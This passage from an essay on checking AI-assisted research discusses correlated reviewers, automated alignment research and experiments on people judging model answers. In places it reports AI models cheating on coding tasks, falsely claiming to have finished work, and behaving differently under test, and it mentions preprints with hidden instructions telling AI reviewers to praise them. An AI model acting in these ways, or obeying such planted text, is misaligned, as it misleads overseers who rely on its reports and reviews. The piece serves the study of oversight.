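A second copy of the same model would technically meet DeBardeleben's demand for a separate approver but wouldn't add much protection. A weaker checker that works differently may add more. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of faults. If the second misses 30%, but independently of the first, the pair will miss 3%. If the second also misses 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the pair will miss 5.5%. For a survey study, the independent check might be a phone call to the survey company.

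### Work that nobody can mark reliably

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable AI model is safe. The paper focuses on judgements that are harder to check than an equation in a journal article, which the journal can later find out was wrong.

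They call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to judge. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people also systematically misjudge. Two possible examples are deciding how much to infer from an honesty test about a model's behaviour outside the test, and combining hundreds of experiments into a single probability that the model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals.

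If people consistently misjudge expert work, AI agents trained on their ratings will learn to produce work that people wrongly approve of. The mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones these people miss. This can happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Sciences usually recover from shared mistakes because later experiments expose them, as happened with the aether that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. But a decisive experiment on a dangerous AI model might require releasing it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* similarly argues that the more directly researchers test such a system's effects, the less safe the test may be.

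Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Agents produce more work than people can read carefully and make strange errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for.

Combining results is risky even if each one is correct. Suppose a safe model always passes each of ten tests, while a dangerous one passes each with a probability of one half. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model has a chance of only 1 in 1,024 of passing them all. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, which would let any dangerous model through:

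$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}024} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$$

The chance is now about one in ten, and running another hundred tests based on that assumption would hardly reduce it.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that AI mistakes are harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. These failures are evidence that models misbehave, but testers caught them, so they aren't evidence that reviewers overlook misbehavior. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

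*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that experimental work will probably be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Anthropic has tested automated researchers on problems such as deception, chosen partly because public benchmarks can measure success. That is a sensible place to start, but success on a benchmark wouldn't show that it measures the right thing.

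Commenters on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an online summary of the argument, raised other objections. One, who works on testing physical AI systems, thought part of the problem was easier than it sounds, because engineers can list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests cover. The commenter conceded that this doesn't help with combining correlated evidence or deciding whether a test is relevant.

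Another commenter expected people to discount AI research instead of being misled by it. If researchers know that some of the work is bad but can't tell which, all of it will sway them less, and a million AI-written papers might count for only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort. But the commenter assumes that people will discount by roughly the right amount.

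### When people judge answers they don't understand

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested something close to that assumption. They gave 106 British freelancers questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.

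Half of the participants also got advice from GPT-4 on what to look up to check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 74% for those without the advice. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without doing any research.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many took the absence of contradictory information as support. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

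An earlier experiment by the same team used GPT-3.5 and gave some participants a short argument for each side. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw both arguments.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and co-authors, in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on factual questions, longer conversations went with more wrong answers. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 75% of the others will score

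$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 85\%$$

without catching a single error by the model. This advantage disappears when the model knows everything the person does, which is when people would most need a way to check it.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of help, using old models and people with no expertise, so we can learn little from their results about longer debates between models or about specialist reviewers. But the results do give us reason to doubt that telling people about a model's mistakes is enough to make them properly sceptical.

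### Testing the checker

The best way to test an AI checker is to give it cases with known answers. The Institute for Replication did this by including papers whose errors it had found earlier but not made public. A journal could also plant errors, for instance by making a spreadsheet formula stop five rows too early. The test would need to include sound packages as well, because otherwise a checker that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

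The journal should mix these cases into its ordinary submissions, as the Houston laboratory does with its examiners, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Recent papers make better test cases than famous ones, because a model's training data may include accounts of famous errors. The test should also include documents designed to manipulate the model, such as the preprints Nikkei found in 2025 that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

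Expert ratings can replace a known answer when the quality of the work is a matter of degree. *BixBench3* had experts rate how faithfully 25 outputs from one model reproduced the published results. Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.76, which is good evidence that the automatic grader ranks work much as experts do. But the researchers also used the experts' comments to improve the grading of those tasks, so repeating the comparison on new tasks would be useful.

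For fuzzy work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or research finished after the model's training data ends. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them.

All these tests measure how well a checker finds faults that somebody already knows about. Comparing two checkers can seem to get round this. Suppose a set of papers contains 1,000 faults and two checkers find 900 each. If they are independent, 810 of those faults will appear on both lists, and a standard method for estimating animal populations gives the correct total:

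$$\frac{900 \times 900}{810} = 1{,}000$$

If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 855 faults will appear on both lists, and the same method will give a total of about 947. Together the checkers will have found 945, so the journal will conclude that only about two faults remain when there are really 55.

Testers can plant only the faults they have thought of. One commenter on the online summary pointed to the formulas banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely the loans were to fail together using data from years when house prices only rose, and testing the formulas on more data from those years would not have revealed the problem. The same commenter recalled that some airliners flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. A checker could have found every departure from the specification that testers planted and still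 missed what was wrong.
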